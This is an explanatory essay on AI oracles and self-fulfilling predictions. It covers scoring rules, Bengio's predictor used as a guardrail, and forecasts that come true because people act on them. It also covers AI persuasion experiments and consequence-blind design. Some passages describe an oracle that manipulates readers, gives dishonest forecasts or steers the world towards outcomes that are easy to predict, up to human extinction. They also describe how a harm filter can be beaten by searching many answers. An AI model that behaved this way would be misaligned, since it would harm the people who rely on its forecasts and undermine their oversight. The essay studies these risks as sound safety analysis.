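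Plan A would have the two countries develop AIs about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them, rather than an oracle, to work on alignment. But the time it provides would also suit a plan that uses an oracle. An agreement that lasted for decades would do much of what a pivotal act was meant to do, and the oracle would be used to find a solution that still worked after the agreement ended.

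### The condition in 2026

Agents are now the leading companies' main product. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described these companies as increasingly focused on systems that plan and act across almost every task people perform. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, attributes the focus on agents to business sense and user demand. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by months.

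Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, often regarded as one of the more cautious AI companies, had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a cautious company behaves this way, a laboratory in a close race is unlikely to choose an oracle.

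AI labs nonetheless paused some training later in the year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

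In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its central demand. On 5 October, witnesses from the laboratories and recently departed employees testified about the risks of AI at a New York City Council hearing, the broadcaster KSAT reported.

So companies will make some sacrifices for safety, even while they compete. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies were trying to make their agents safer, not to give them up. A company that chose an oracle over agents would have to accept lower revenue and slower work for as long as the plan lasted. On this evidence, no leading company meets the condition.

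### Predictors as guardrails for agents

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio said he had put too much emphasis on predictors as safe oracles when people were asking for agents. He has adapted his proposal and now wants to use a predictor first as a guardrail on other companies' agents.

In a later step, Bengio would build an agent from the predictor by asking it which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This resembles the loop described above, except that the question also asks about safety. He believes that mathematical guarantees like those he claims for the predictor can be extended to the agent, though he described this work as recent and had said little about it in public.

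A guardrail avoids most of the drawbacks of an oracle, because the company can keep selling agents and nobody has to approve each action by hand. Bengio also says developers could reuse most of their current techniques and data. Funding is still an obstacle, since LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars and training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

Wiblin doubted Bengio's further claim that the design might be more capable than current ones, because companies would then be investing more in it. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand the proposal, whose mathematics he had not published at the time, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing designs. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might risk trying it, since a leader would fall behind if it moved a fifth of its staff to a project that failed.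 Bengio found this plausible, but neither of them had a particular company in mind.

If the predictor is used as a guardrail, the plan requires companies to install it and obey it even when it blocks something profitable, but no longer requires a leading company to give up agents. A guardrail doesn't protect against a developer who refuses to use one, however, so it isn't a pivotal act.

### Misuse and rivals

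Whoever owns a perfectly safe oracle still chooses what to ask it. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Branwen quotes, Nick Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might not use it for the common good. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident. His guarantees cover what an AI does of its own accord, but someone could still remove the guardrail or use the AI to seize power.

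He proposes a political agreement under which countries that develop advanced AI would do so safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He would also spread control over many parties. This reduces the danger from any one owner but, like Critch's pivotal process, rules out acting alone.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes the opposite danger, that if many groups have AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, whoever attacks first probably wins. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each group would be better off if all held back, but any group that waits risks being attacked first. Oracles would slow this down because people would have to carry out the attack, but they would not prevent it if their answers included designs for new weapons or for an agent.

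One reader objected that if whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act must also be feasible, since both depend on stopping all rivals. The post's author accepted this but feared that the least scrupulous owner would act first, while better people hesitated to risk mass destruction. The post gives two reasons for hope: a few owners with similar values might act together, and the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers.

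Since the laboratories don't appear to be planning a pivotal act, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* recommends global regulation of hardware and data instead. That would protect people from rivals whether or not an oracle existed, but it would not stop an oracle's legitimate owner from misusing it.

To address that problem, Bostrom suggests an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would lead to catastrophe. Such an oracle would have to consider the effects of its answers, which a consequence-blind oracle must not do when choosing a prediction. The builders would therefore need to separate the decision to refuse from the prediction.

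## How can a prediction change what it predicts, and what would an oracle scored on accuracy report?

A forecast changes events when people act differently because of it. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Performative Prediction*, which introduced the term for predictions that influence what they predict. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a warning about an epidemic may lead a government to take drastic measures, which make the warning look exaggerated if they work.

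Most of the theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. If forecasts do affect outcomes, an oracle can improve its accuracy either by predicting better or by giving forecasts that make the outcomes easier to predict.

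### Fixed points

Let *p* be the probability that the oracle announces, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of the event once people know the announcement. For tomorrow's rain, *f*(*p*) is the same whatever *p* is, but for a bank failure or an election it may change with *p*. An announcement is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, trace this idea to two papers from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon, which showed that a public prediction can be a fixed point.

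If *f* has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point. The true probability can't be below the announcement when the oracle announces 0 percent, or above it when the oracle announces 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some announcement from 0 to 100 percent. If the true probability always changes by less than the announcement does, there is only one fixed point.

The expected squared error is the same as for a rain forecast, except that the true probability now depends on the announcement:

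(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first part is the inaccuracy of the announcement, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. An oracle whose announcements affect events can reduce both, and may make a somewhat inaccurate announcement if that makes the event more predictable.

### Three worked cases

In each of these cases, the oracle knows *f* and picks the announcement with the lowest expected error, counting the effect of the announcement itself. (Whether training would produce an oracle that chooses in this way is a separate question.)

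Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces an 80 percent chance of failure, enough depositors withdraw their money to make that forecast correct. If it announces 30 percent, most of them leave their money in the bank, and that forecast is correct too. Either forecast would be honest, and the first part of the error would be zero. The remaining error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the higher forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the lower one. An oracle scored on accuracy therefore announces 80 percent and probably ruins the bank, because the outcome is less uncertain at 80 percent than at 30. The score doesn't take into account which outcome people want, so with fixed points at 20 and 70 percent, the same rule would favor the 20 percent forecast and the bank would probably survive.

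In the next case, the oracle avoids the only fixed point. Suppose donors and volunteers desert a candidate who looks likely to lose, so that her chance of winning is *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p*. She has a 20 percent chance if the oracle says she will certainly lose and a 60 percent chance if it says she will certainly win. The accurate announcement is 33 percent, since 0.2 + 0.4 × ⅓ = ⅓, and its expected error is 0.222. Substituting *f* into the formula for the error gives 0.2 + 0.2*p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero, so the oracle announces that she has no chance. Her true chance is then 20 percent, and the inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the error. But the announcement also makes the race more predictable, which reduces the part of the error that comes from unpredictability from 0.222 to 0.16. The total is 0.20, lower than the 0.222 expected from the accurate announcement.

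Several forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and an oracle scored on accuracy can still do better by giving a false one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, which depends on how readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so an oracle restricted to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But under the paper's formula for the readers' reaction, announcing that a run is certain scores better than any honest forecast, because the true probability is then about 95 percent and the error falls to 0.054.

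Finally, suppose a patient has a 10 percent risk of death if doctors treat him and a 90 percent risk if they don't, and they treat him only if the forecast risk exceeds 70 percent. No forecast can be correct. Any forecast above 70 percent leads to treatment and a true risk of 10 percent, while any forecast of 70 percent or less leaves him untreated, with a true risk of 90 percent. (*f* can lack a fixed point because it jumps at the threshold.) The most useful forecast would be 90 percent, since it gets the patient treated, but its expected error is 0.73. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, which is as close to 90 as the oracle can get without triggering treatment and has an expected error of only 0.13. Hudson gives a nearly identical example from an intensive care unit, in which the most accurate forecast causes the highest mortality.

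### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses of "best prediction" when predictions affect outcomes. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have lower error on the data that the stable one produces. For a single probability scored by a proper rule, this is the same as a fixed point. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each prediction is scored on the data that it produces. In the candidate's case, the stable prediction is 33 percent and the optimal one is 0.

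Developers often reach stable predictions unintentionally, because they usually retrain a model on recent data when its accuracy declines. If the oracle first gives the candidate no chance, such candidates win 20 percent of the time. The retrained oracle announces 20 percent, which raises the true figure to 28 percent. The next rounds give 31 and 32 percent, and the forecasts settle at 33 percent. Each retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed and fits the forecast to them, so the process never leads back to announcing 0, which would score better.

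Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the candidate's numbers match their example at the upper limit of the influence they allow. If the oracle announced even odds, her true chance would be 40 percent, an underlying disadvantage of 10 percentage points. If *μ* is this disadvantage and *ε* is the strength of the announcement's influence, here 0.4, then the stable forecast is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) below even odds, or about 17 points. The optimal forecast is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) below, or 50 points. Influence therefore exaggerates a small disadvantage even when the forecast is honest, and does so far more when the forecaster exploits that influence.

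Their main theorem shows that retraining settles if the penalty is smooth and curved enough and the world doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. The patient's forecast, for example, never settles. When the model predicts a 90 percent risk, doctors treat him, so the next model predicts a 10 percent risk for such patients. Doctors then stop treating them, and the risk returns to 90 percent.

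Even when retraining settles on a stable prediction, the outcome can be bad. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that starts at 55 percent and keeps correcting itself drifts down to 10 percent, while one that starts at 65 percent drifts up to 90. The bank's fate depends on the first guess. Retraining doesn't select for either outcome, unlike an oracle that picks the 90 percent world to get a better score.

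### How dishonest the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that replacing squared error with another proper scoring rule cannot remove the problem completely. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the world could react to predictions in a way that makes that probability the only fixed point, yet gives a different report a better score. Such cases are common. If one draws *f* at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

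They also limit how large the dishonesty can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the limit follows from a short calculation. The expected error simplifies to *p*² + (1 − 2*p*)*f*(*p*). At the minimum, its slope is zero, which gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the change in the true probability per unit of change in the announcement. When announcements tend to fulfil themselves, *f*′ is positive and the oracle exaggerates, pushing its report further from even odds than the truth. When they tend to defeat themselves, the report errs in the opposite direction. Since *p* is never more than ½ away from even odds, the gap between report and truth is at most half the greatest sensitivity of *f*. In the candidate's case the sensitivity is 0.4, so the largest possible gap is 20 percentage points, and the oracle's best report reaches it. If a forecast had a sensitivity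 of 0.02, the gap could not exceed one point.

The candidate's case therefore requires less influence than the bank's. If a prediction has any influence on the outcome, a small lie can score better than an honest report. But for the bank to have fixed points at both 30 and 80 percent, a 50-point change in the announcement has to move the true probability by 50 points, which is an average sensitivity of 1. An oracle can choose between two such fixed points only where people react very strongly to its predictions.

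For questions with two outcomes, developers can in principle make the dishonesty as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that do this by making the penalties grow exponentially across the range of probabilities. But with a sensitivity of 0.4, a rule of this type that guarantees an error of at most one percentage point penalizes the same small misreport about 800 times as heavily near 67 percent as near 50 percent, so an AI trained on it might learn to forecast well near 67 percent and badly near 50. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect. These rules also keep the oracle close to a fixed point but don't remove its preference among fixed points, so it could still choose the failing bank.

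With three or more outcomes, even this repair is impossible. For any proper scoring rule the developers choose, the world could react to predictions in a way that makes the highest-scoring report wrong by at least a certain amount. When predictions have only a weak influence, that amount shrinks only in proportion to the influence. This matters for the plan because few of the questions people would ask a powerful oracle have yes-or-no answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model covers only two outcomes and adds audits of the forecaster.

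To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways in which a forecast could influence the outcomes and looked for the best-scoring report in each, obtaining results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. Stronger influence was only loosely associated with larger errors. The simulated reactions were linear and weren't based on any real forecast, so the figures show the size of the effect in a toy model and can't be applied to an actual oracle.

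### Forecasts that have come true because people acted on them

In the theorems, the danger depends on how strongly people react to forecasts. In medicine, that reaction can decide the outcome, since a bad prognosis is often why doctors end treatment. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025) examined 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. When 38 international experts reviewed those deaths, they believed that 913 of the patients (64 percent) had had some chance of recovery if treatment had continued. This figure is based on expert opinion, since nobody can observe what would have happened, and "some chance" may mean a small one. But the original doctors' forecasts couldn't be checked either, and each death appeared to confirm the forecast. A study by Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), *Neuroprognostication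 after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, avoids this problem by following only patients whose life support continued.

Statistical models can produce the same pattern. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. A check of the model's performance would find that it separates long-term from short-term survivors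 even better than before.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, its use has not changed outcomes. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 30 percent risk die. If this is true at both times, the death rate in that group has not changed. A model that helps doctors save patients should therefore start to look wrong, and a hospital that judged it on continued accuracy might withdraw it.

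Zezulka and Genin find a similar danger in employment services. In Swiss administrative data, unemployed people at high risk of staying out of work had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. If an agency used risk forecasts to exclude them, the forecasts would come true. Zezulka and Genin contrast this with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Few such patients had died because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors relied on the model and sent them home, more would die, and people could see that the forecast was wrong. The error is harder to see when a forecast fulfils itself, because the outcome looks like evidence that nothing could have been done.

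It may be impossible to tell from an oracle's track record alone whether its predictions have influenced events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no feasible computation can distinguish from the true outcomes. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that an oracle's predictions have not influenced events.

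### How strongly text can move people

In the medical cases, forecasts affected outcomes through the decisions based on them. An oracle that explains its answers in prose can also influence people by arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current AI systems do this. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

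Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

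When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is somewhat reassuring for elections, where people may vote long after a conversation, but less so for an oracle's operators, who may act on an answer within days.

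The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and had it write messages of about 50 words, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar finding from earlier experiments, in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model. So keeping an oracle's answers short, as *An AI-in-a-box success model* suggests, should reduce its influence. Some influence would remain, because the restricted AI matched the coached debaters, who still moved opinions by 9.7 points.

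Checking the facts offers only limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Persuasion also doesn't require false claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 percent of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the threshold for accuracy. An oracle could influence its readers through its choice of true statements, and a reader who checked every one would find nothing wrong. The same study found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them, but operators can warn readers only if they know about the attempt themselves.

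The AI systems in the main experiments had instructions to persuade, and their audience was paid volunteers talking to strangers. Nobody tested whether an AI would try to bring about an event in order to predict it better. The results also don't give a value of *f*′ for any real forecast, since moving an opinion by 13 points is not the same as moving the probability of an election result or a bank failure by 13 points. But they make it hard to argue that a system restricted to text has little influence. An oracle's readers would probably be easier to influence than these volunteers, because they would have built the oracle in order to follow its advice.

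### A world that is easier to predict without people

In the most extreme version of the worry, an oracle scored on accuracy would bring about human extinction because, as Hudson puts it, "a dead human is more predictable than a live one." An oracle forecasting next winter's influenza deaths would be very uncertain about viruses, vaccines and school holidays. If nobody were alive next winter, it could correctly forecast zero deaths. The logic is the same as for the oracle's preference for the failing bank, and it requires no hostility towards people.

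Steering the world to a particular outcome requires a great deal of power, since some answer the oracle is able to give must actually lead to that outcome. A percentage usually can't do that. Whatever number the oracle announces about the candidate, her chance of winning stays between 20 and 60 percent. A long technical answer is more powerful because it may contain the design of a machine or an organism that people go on to build. The plan for a pivotal act relies on answers of this kind because of that power. An oracle that isn't myopic could also use a series of answers to achieve what no single answer could.

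The oracle would also have to foresee the consequences better than the people who check its work. It would need to know that a design has a fatal flaw, that its readers will miss the flaw, and that nobody will stop the project in time. If it were unsure about any of this, the attempt might make next winter harder to predict and so reduce its accuracy. An oracle with modest knowledge of the world would therefore have little reason to try, but the plan calls for one that knows more than human experts.

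An oracle could also make a number predictable with far less influence than it would need to cause extinction. For example, it could lead the health ministry to stop counting influenza deaths and publish the same figure every year. Hudson mentions inflation, crime and health care as areas in which an oracle might push events towards whatever is easiest to forecast. Governments and central banks regularly act on forecasts in these areas, so the necessary influence is already there. An oracle could do considerable damage while improving its record of accuracy, long before it could threaten anyone's survival.

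## Why should an oracle ignore the effects of its predictions, even good ones?

Hudson and Treutlein want an oracle to ignore the effects of its predictions altogether, including the good ones. If an oracle can steer events towards whatever is easiest to forecast, people could try to build one that steers them towards better outcomes instead. In the case of the bank with two self-fulfilling forecasts, that oracle would announce the lower risk, so that the bank probably survives. This seems sensible, but Hudson and Treutlein argue that it brings back the very problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

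### The argument

Their main example is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. They also cite two online prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a research partner or a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether anyone gets in touch.

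The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. For some questions, several different predictions would each come true if the oracle announced them.
2. The oracle announces only one of them, so something has to determine which.
3. If the oracle decides by comparing the outcomes, it needs a standard for ranking them.
4. If the standard is what is best for humanity, somebody has to give the oracle the right values. Nobody knows how to do this for an agent, and the point of building an oracle was to make it unnecessary.
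5. If the standard is anything else, the oracle steers the world towards a goal that people did not choose.
6. The oracle should therefore not compare outcomes at all when it decides what to predict.

Accuracy falls under step 5. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is undesirable for an oracle to have an incentive to bring about more predictable outcomes, even if its forecasts stay roughly accurate. Hubinger and colleagues add that an oracle pursuing some unknown measure would probably be more dangerous than one pursuing accuracy.

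The plan needs an oracle for questions whose answers could reshape the world, where it is much harder to say which outcome is best than it is for a bank. Preferring a solvent bank to a failed one doesn't take a complete theory of human values, so step 4 may look too strict if we consider only that example. People would also struggle to tell whether the oracle had the right values, because its record would be equally accurate whichever self-fulfilling prediction it made. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers who could specify the outcomes they want could reward predictions for bringing those outcomes about, but they would then have built an agent.

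Step 6 also assumes that ignoring outcomes is safer than comparing them by a bad standard. An oracle that tossed a coin between the two bank forecasts would still pick the harmful one half the time, but it would not be searching for any particular outcome. Suppose that one in a million of the answers an oracle could give would lead to a disaster that made the following year very easy to forecast. An oracle that picked at random would have a one in a million chance of giving that answer. If it instead chose answers to make the year easy to forecast, and could foresee the disaster, it would give that answer every time. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the statistical mark of intention as reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Ignoring effects is therefore much better protection against rare catastrophes than against more likely harms, such as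 the one in the bank example.

### What consequence-blindness means

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any relation between its prediction and its model of the world, and consequence-aware if it takes that relation into account. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle gives to the event. A consequence-blind oracle treats *q* as fixed, like the chance of rain, so under a proper scoring rule it maximizes its expected score by announcing *q*. A consequence-aware oracle replaces *q* with *f*(*p*), which depends on its announcement *p*, so it has the incentives to steer shown in the bank and candidate examples.

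This definition leaves open where *q* comes from. The oracle might take it from an imagined world in which nobody reads the answer, as a counterfactual oracle does. Or it might have an accurate model of the real world, including the computer it runs on and the people waiting for the answer, but not recognise that computer as itself. To predict the world, it would then have to predict what the computer will announce, which depends on what the computer predicts about its own announcement, and so on. It could still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. Hudson and Treutlein find this worrying because nobody knows which forecast it would reach, but less worrying than a forecast selected to serve a goal.

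The oracle can stop the regress by assuming that people will hear a simpler forecaster's announcement instead of its own. If the simpler forecaster gives even odds to the candidate whose chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.4*p*, then *q* is 40 percent and the oracle announces 40 percent. Hudson and Treutlein say that a consequence-blind oracle has only one valid prediction, because the rest of the world is constant from its perspective. This is true when the oracle uses a simpler forecaster's announcement, but it can fail if the oracle has to guess its own.

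### Lonely causal decision theory

Hudson and Treutlein also describe consequence-blindness as following a "lonely causal decision theory". A decision theory is a rule for choosing between options given one's beliefs, and causal decision theory counts only what a choice would cause. Suppose two newspapers each run a copy of the same oracle. Each copy could reason that the other will announce the same number, and pick the number that scores best if both papers print it. A copy that follows causal decision theory doesn't reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice. But it still considers how its readers will react, because its announcement causes their reactions.

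The "lonely" part also removes the readers' reactions. A lonely decision-maker assumes that its choice has no effect on what any other agent does. It can expect a dropped glass to break, but it can't expect a remark to change anybody's behaviour, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* presents the idea as a way to forbid deception while keeping everything else that makes an AI competent.

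An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, so if it ignores its effect on them, it can't choose answers for their effect on the world. But this depends on what the oracle counts as an agent. If a simple trading program buys shares whenever the forecast rises, and the oracle regards the program as a mechanism rather than an agent, it could still choose forecasts for their effect on the program.

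Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness "somewhat nebulous" because a prediction can influence events in many ways. Users may react to it, and other AIs may predict what the oracle will say and act on that. A prediction can also change which questions people ask next, and how many. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictor learns, and they aren't sure that a decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

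### Predicting effects and choosing by them

A consequence-blind oracle can know a lot about the effects of predictions. It needs to understand how rumours start bank runs, or it will forecast banks badly. It can also answer direct questions about effects, such as what depositors would do if a newspaper reported that their bank had an 80 percent risk of failure. But when it forecasts that risk itself, it must not choose the number for its effect on depositors.

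Bengio and colleagues make this distinction central to Scientist AI. They want to train their predictor to forecast even the effects of its own published answers, by asking what would follow if somebody set the published figure to 80 percent. The word "set" matters because a figure of 80 percent would normally also be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If somebody sets the figure by hand, it is not evidence about the bank's past, so the predictor has to estimate only what the figure would cause.

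This knowledge is still risky, because an oracle needs it to choose answers by their effects. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* warns that a predictor that includes its interactions with people in its model of the world can start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions. Answers about effects also have effects. For example, depositors who read that they would panic at a forecast of 80 percent may start to panic. The oracle therefore has to be consequence-blind when it answers these questions too.

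People can't check an oracle for consequence-blindness just by reading its answers. Two oracles might both announce 80 percent, one because it has examined the bank's loans and the other because a failing bank is easier to forecast. *thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a closely related property in terms of a model's internals. If running the model takes a billion low-level instructions, it has this property only if each one executes for reasons unrelated to any expected effect on the real world. This standard is very strict, and confirming that a model meets it would take a detailed understanding of the model.

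### Errors about a world that reacts

One objection is that a consequence-blind oracle will be wrong whenever people react to it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it, so influence is not a fault to correct. He particularly objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this assumption is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation that no longer holds.

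The error can be small. When the oracle announces that the candidate has a 40 percent chance, her true chance becomes 36 percent, so the forecast is off by four points. A consequence-aware oracle scored on accuracy would announce zero and be off by 20 points. In general, the consequence-blind forecast is off by at most the event's sensitivity times the gap between the announcement the oracle assumed and the one it made. For the candidate, this is 0.4 times 10 points, or four points.

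In medicine, the error can be much larger, and it can help or harm. The patient in the earlier example has a 90 percent risk of death without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it, and his doctors treat him only if the forecast exceeds 70 percent. If they wouldn't treat him without a forecast, an oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer predicts 90 percent. The doctors then treat him and he probably lives, so the forecast is wrong but works as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, since people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to help prevent them.

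But suppose the doctors would normally treat him. The oracle then announces a 10 percent risk, they withhold the treatment, and his risk rises to 90 percent. This is a serious drawback of consequence-blindness, but a consequence-aware oracle scored on accuracy would also leave him untreated. The doctors would do better to ask for his risk with treatment and his risk without it, though such forecasts have their own problems.

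### Disasters that a caring oracle would prevent

Ignoring a forecast's effects looks worse when the forecast causes a disaster. Suppose an oracle that ignores them puts a bank's risk of failure at 80 percent, and publishing that figure starts a run. An oracle that aimed to protect depositors might have announced 30 percent, which would also have been accurate once published, and probably saved the bank. The second oracle does better here, which is consistent with Hudson and Treutlein's argument, but nobody knows how to build one reliably.

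Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to think that self-fulfilling forecasts will often be harmless. A forecast affects the world through the people who hear it, and they won't take an action if they can see that it will end badly for them. The forecast also needs to look only good enough for people to go along with it, so the oracle may have little reason to make the future look better than it is. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried, because they think a steering oracle would have an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated situations far in the future.

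Both texts acknowledge that people may help fulfil a forecast even if they dislike the result. Anyone who hears that share prices will fall is better off selling, although shareholders as a group would be better off if nobody sold. Depositors who hear that their bank will fail are in the same position. Readers' good sense is therefore little protection against a bank run, and it would be safer to have someone decide whether to publish the forecast at all.

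### Withholding an answer

Deciding whether to publish an answer requires considering the consequences, so something other than the predictor has to make the decision, as with the refusals that Bostrom suggests. In LawZero's design, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm. The program then applies a rule that people can inspect, withholding the answer if the increase is above a set limit.

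Someone still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues consider this a very difficult question about values, and say that a definition that withstood strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They believe an imperfect definition is enough for their purpose, because it is used only in the guardrail and not in training the predictor. This is plausible as long as nothing is searching for harmful answers that the definition misses. It is less plausible if operators generate thousands of answers and publish whichever one passes, because that process amounts to such a search.

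Withholding a prediction also has effects. If a regulator usually publishes the oracle's forecast for every bank but omits the forecast for one, depositors may suspect that bank is in trouble. Heitzig's model treats a refusal to answer as another possible answer, which can prompt its own reaction.

### Leaving the choice to people or a fixed rule

People could also have the oracle list the self-fulfilling forecasts, then choose one themselves or write a program to choose. LawZero would leave the choice to a separate program that follows explicit, audited criteria. This seems manageable with two or three possible forecasts. But a program that compared millions of long answers and published the one with the best predicted outcome would be an agent, even if the predictor inside it completely ignored the effects of its predictions.

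Heitzig wants the oracle to have no choice to make when it receives a question. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true, although the 80 percent one is unstable, since a slightly different forecast would send the startup towards one of the other two. Whichever number the oracle gives, it makes a decision about the founder's future on grounds that weren't part of her question. Heitzig therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities calculated by a rule fixed in advance.

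The rule has to allow for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. If the oracle reports a range from 10 to 90 percent, for example, an optimistic investor may act as if it had said 90. Heitzig requires the reported set to contain every probability that could result from a reader acting on some part of it, and nothing else. Several sets may meet this condition, but a theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and he would report that one.

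The calculation starts with the chance of success if the oracle says nothing, which is 40 percent in the example. It then adds the chance that would result from announcing 40 percent, which is about 31 percent, and does the same for every combination of the values found so far until nothing new appears. The final set covers roughly 10 to 26 percent, plus a few isolated values up to 40. It includes the self-fulfilling forecast of 10 percent but neither of the higher ones, because the calculation started below 80 percent and moved down. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes all the self-fulfilling forecasts and gives a range from 10 to 90 percent.

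As Heitzig says, choosing among these rules is a real modelling decision. Investors who read "10 to 26 percent" would probably respond to the founder very differently from investors who read "10 to 90 percent". Fixing the rule in advance prevents the oracle from adapting its choice to a case to get an outcome it prefers. But the designers' choice still affects the founder, and they made it before they knew anything about her startup.

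People who publish forecasts or act on them remain responsible for the effects. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses credit scores that help cause the financial distress they predict. Using such a score requires a moral justification. Consequence-blindness is a safety requirement for the predictor and doesn't provide that justification. A regulator with a perfectly consequence-blind oracle would still have to decide whether warning depositors was worth the risk of starting a bank run.

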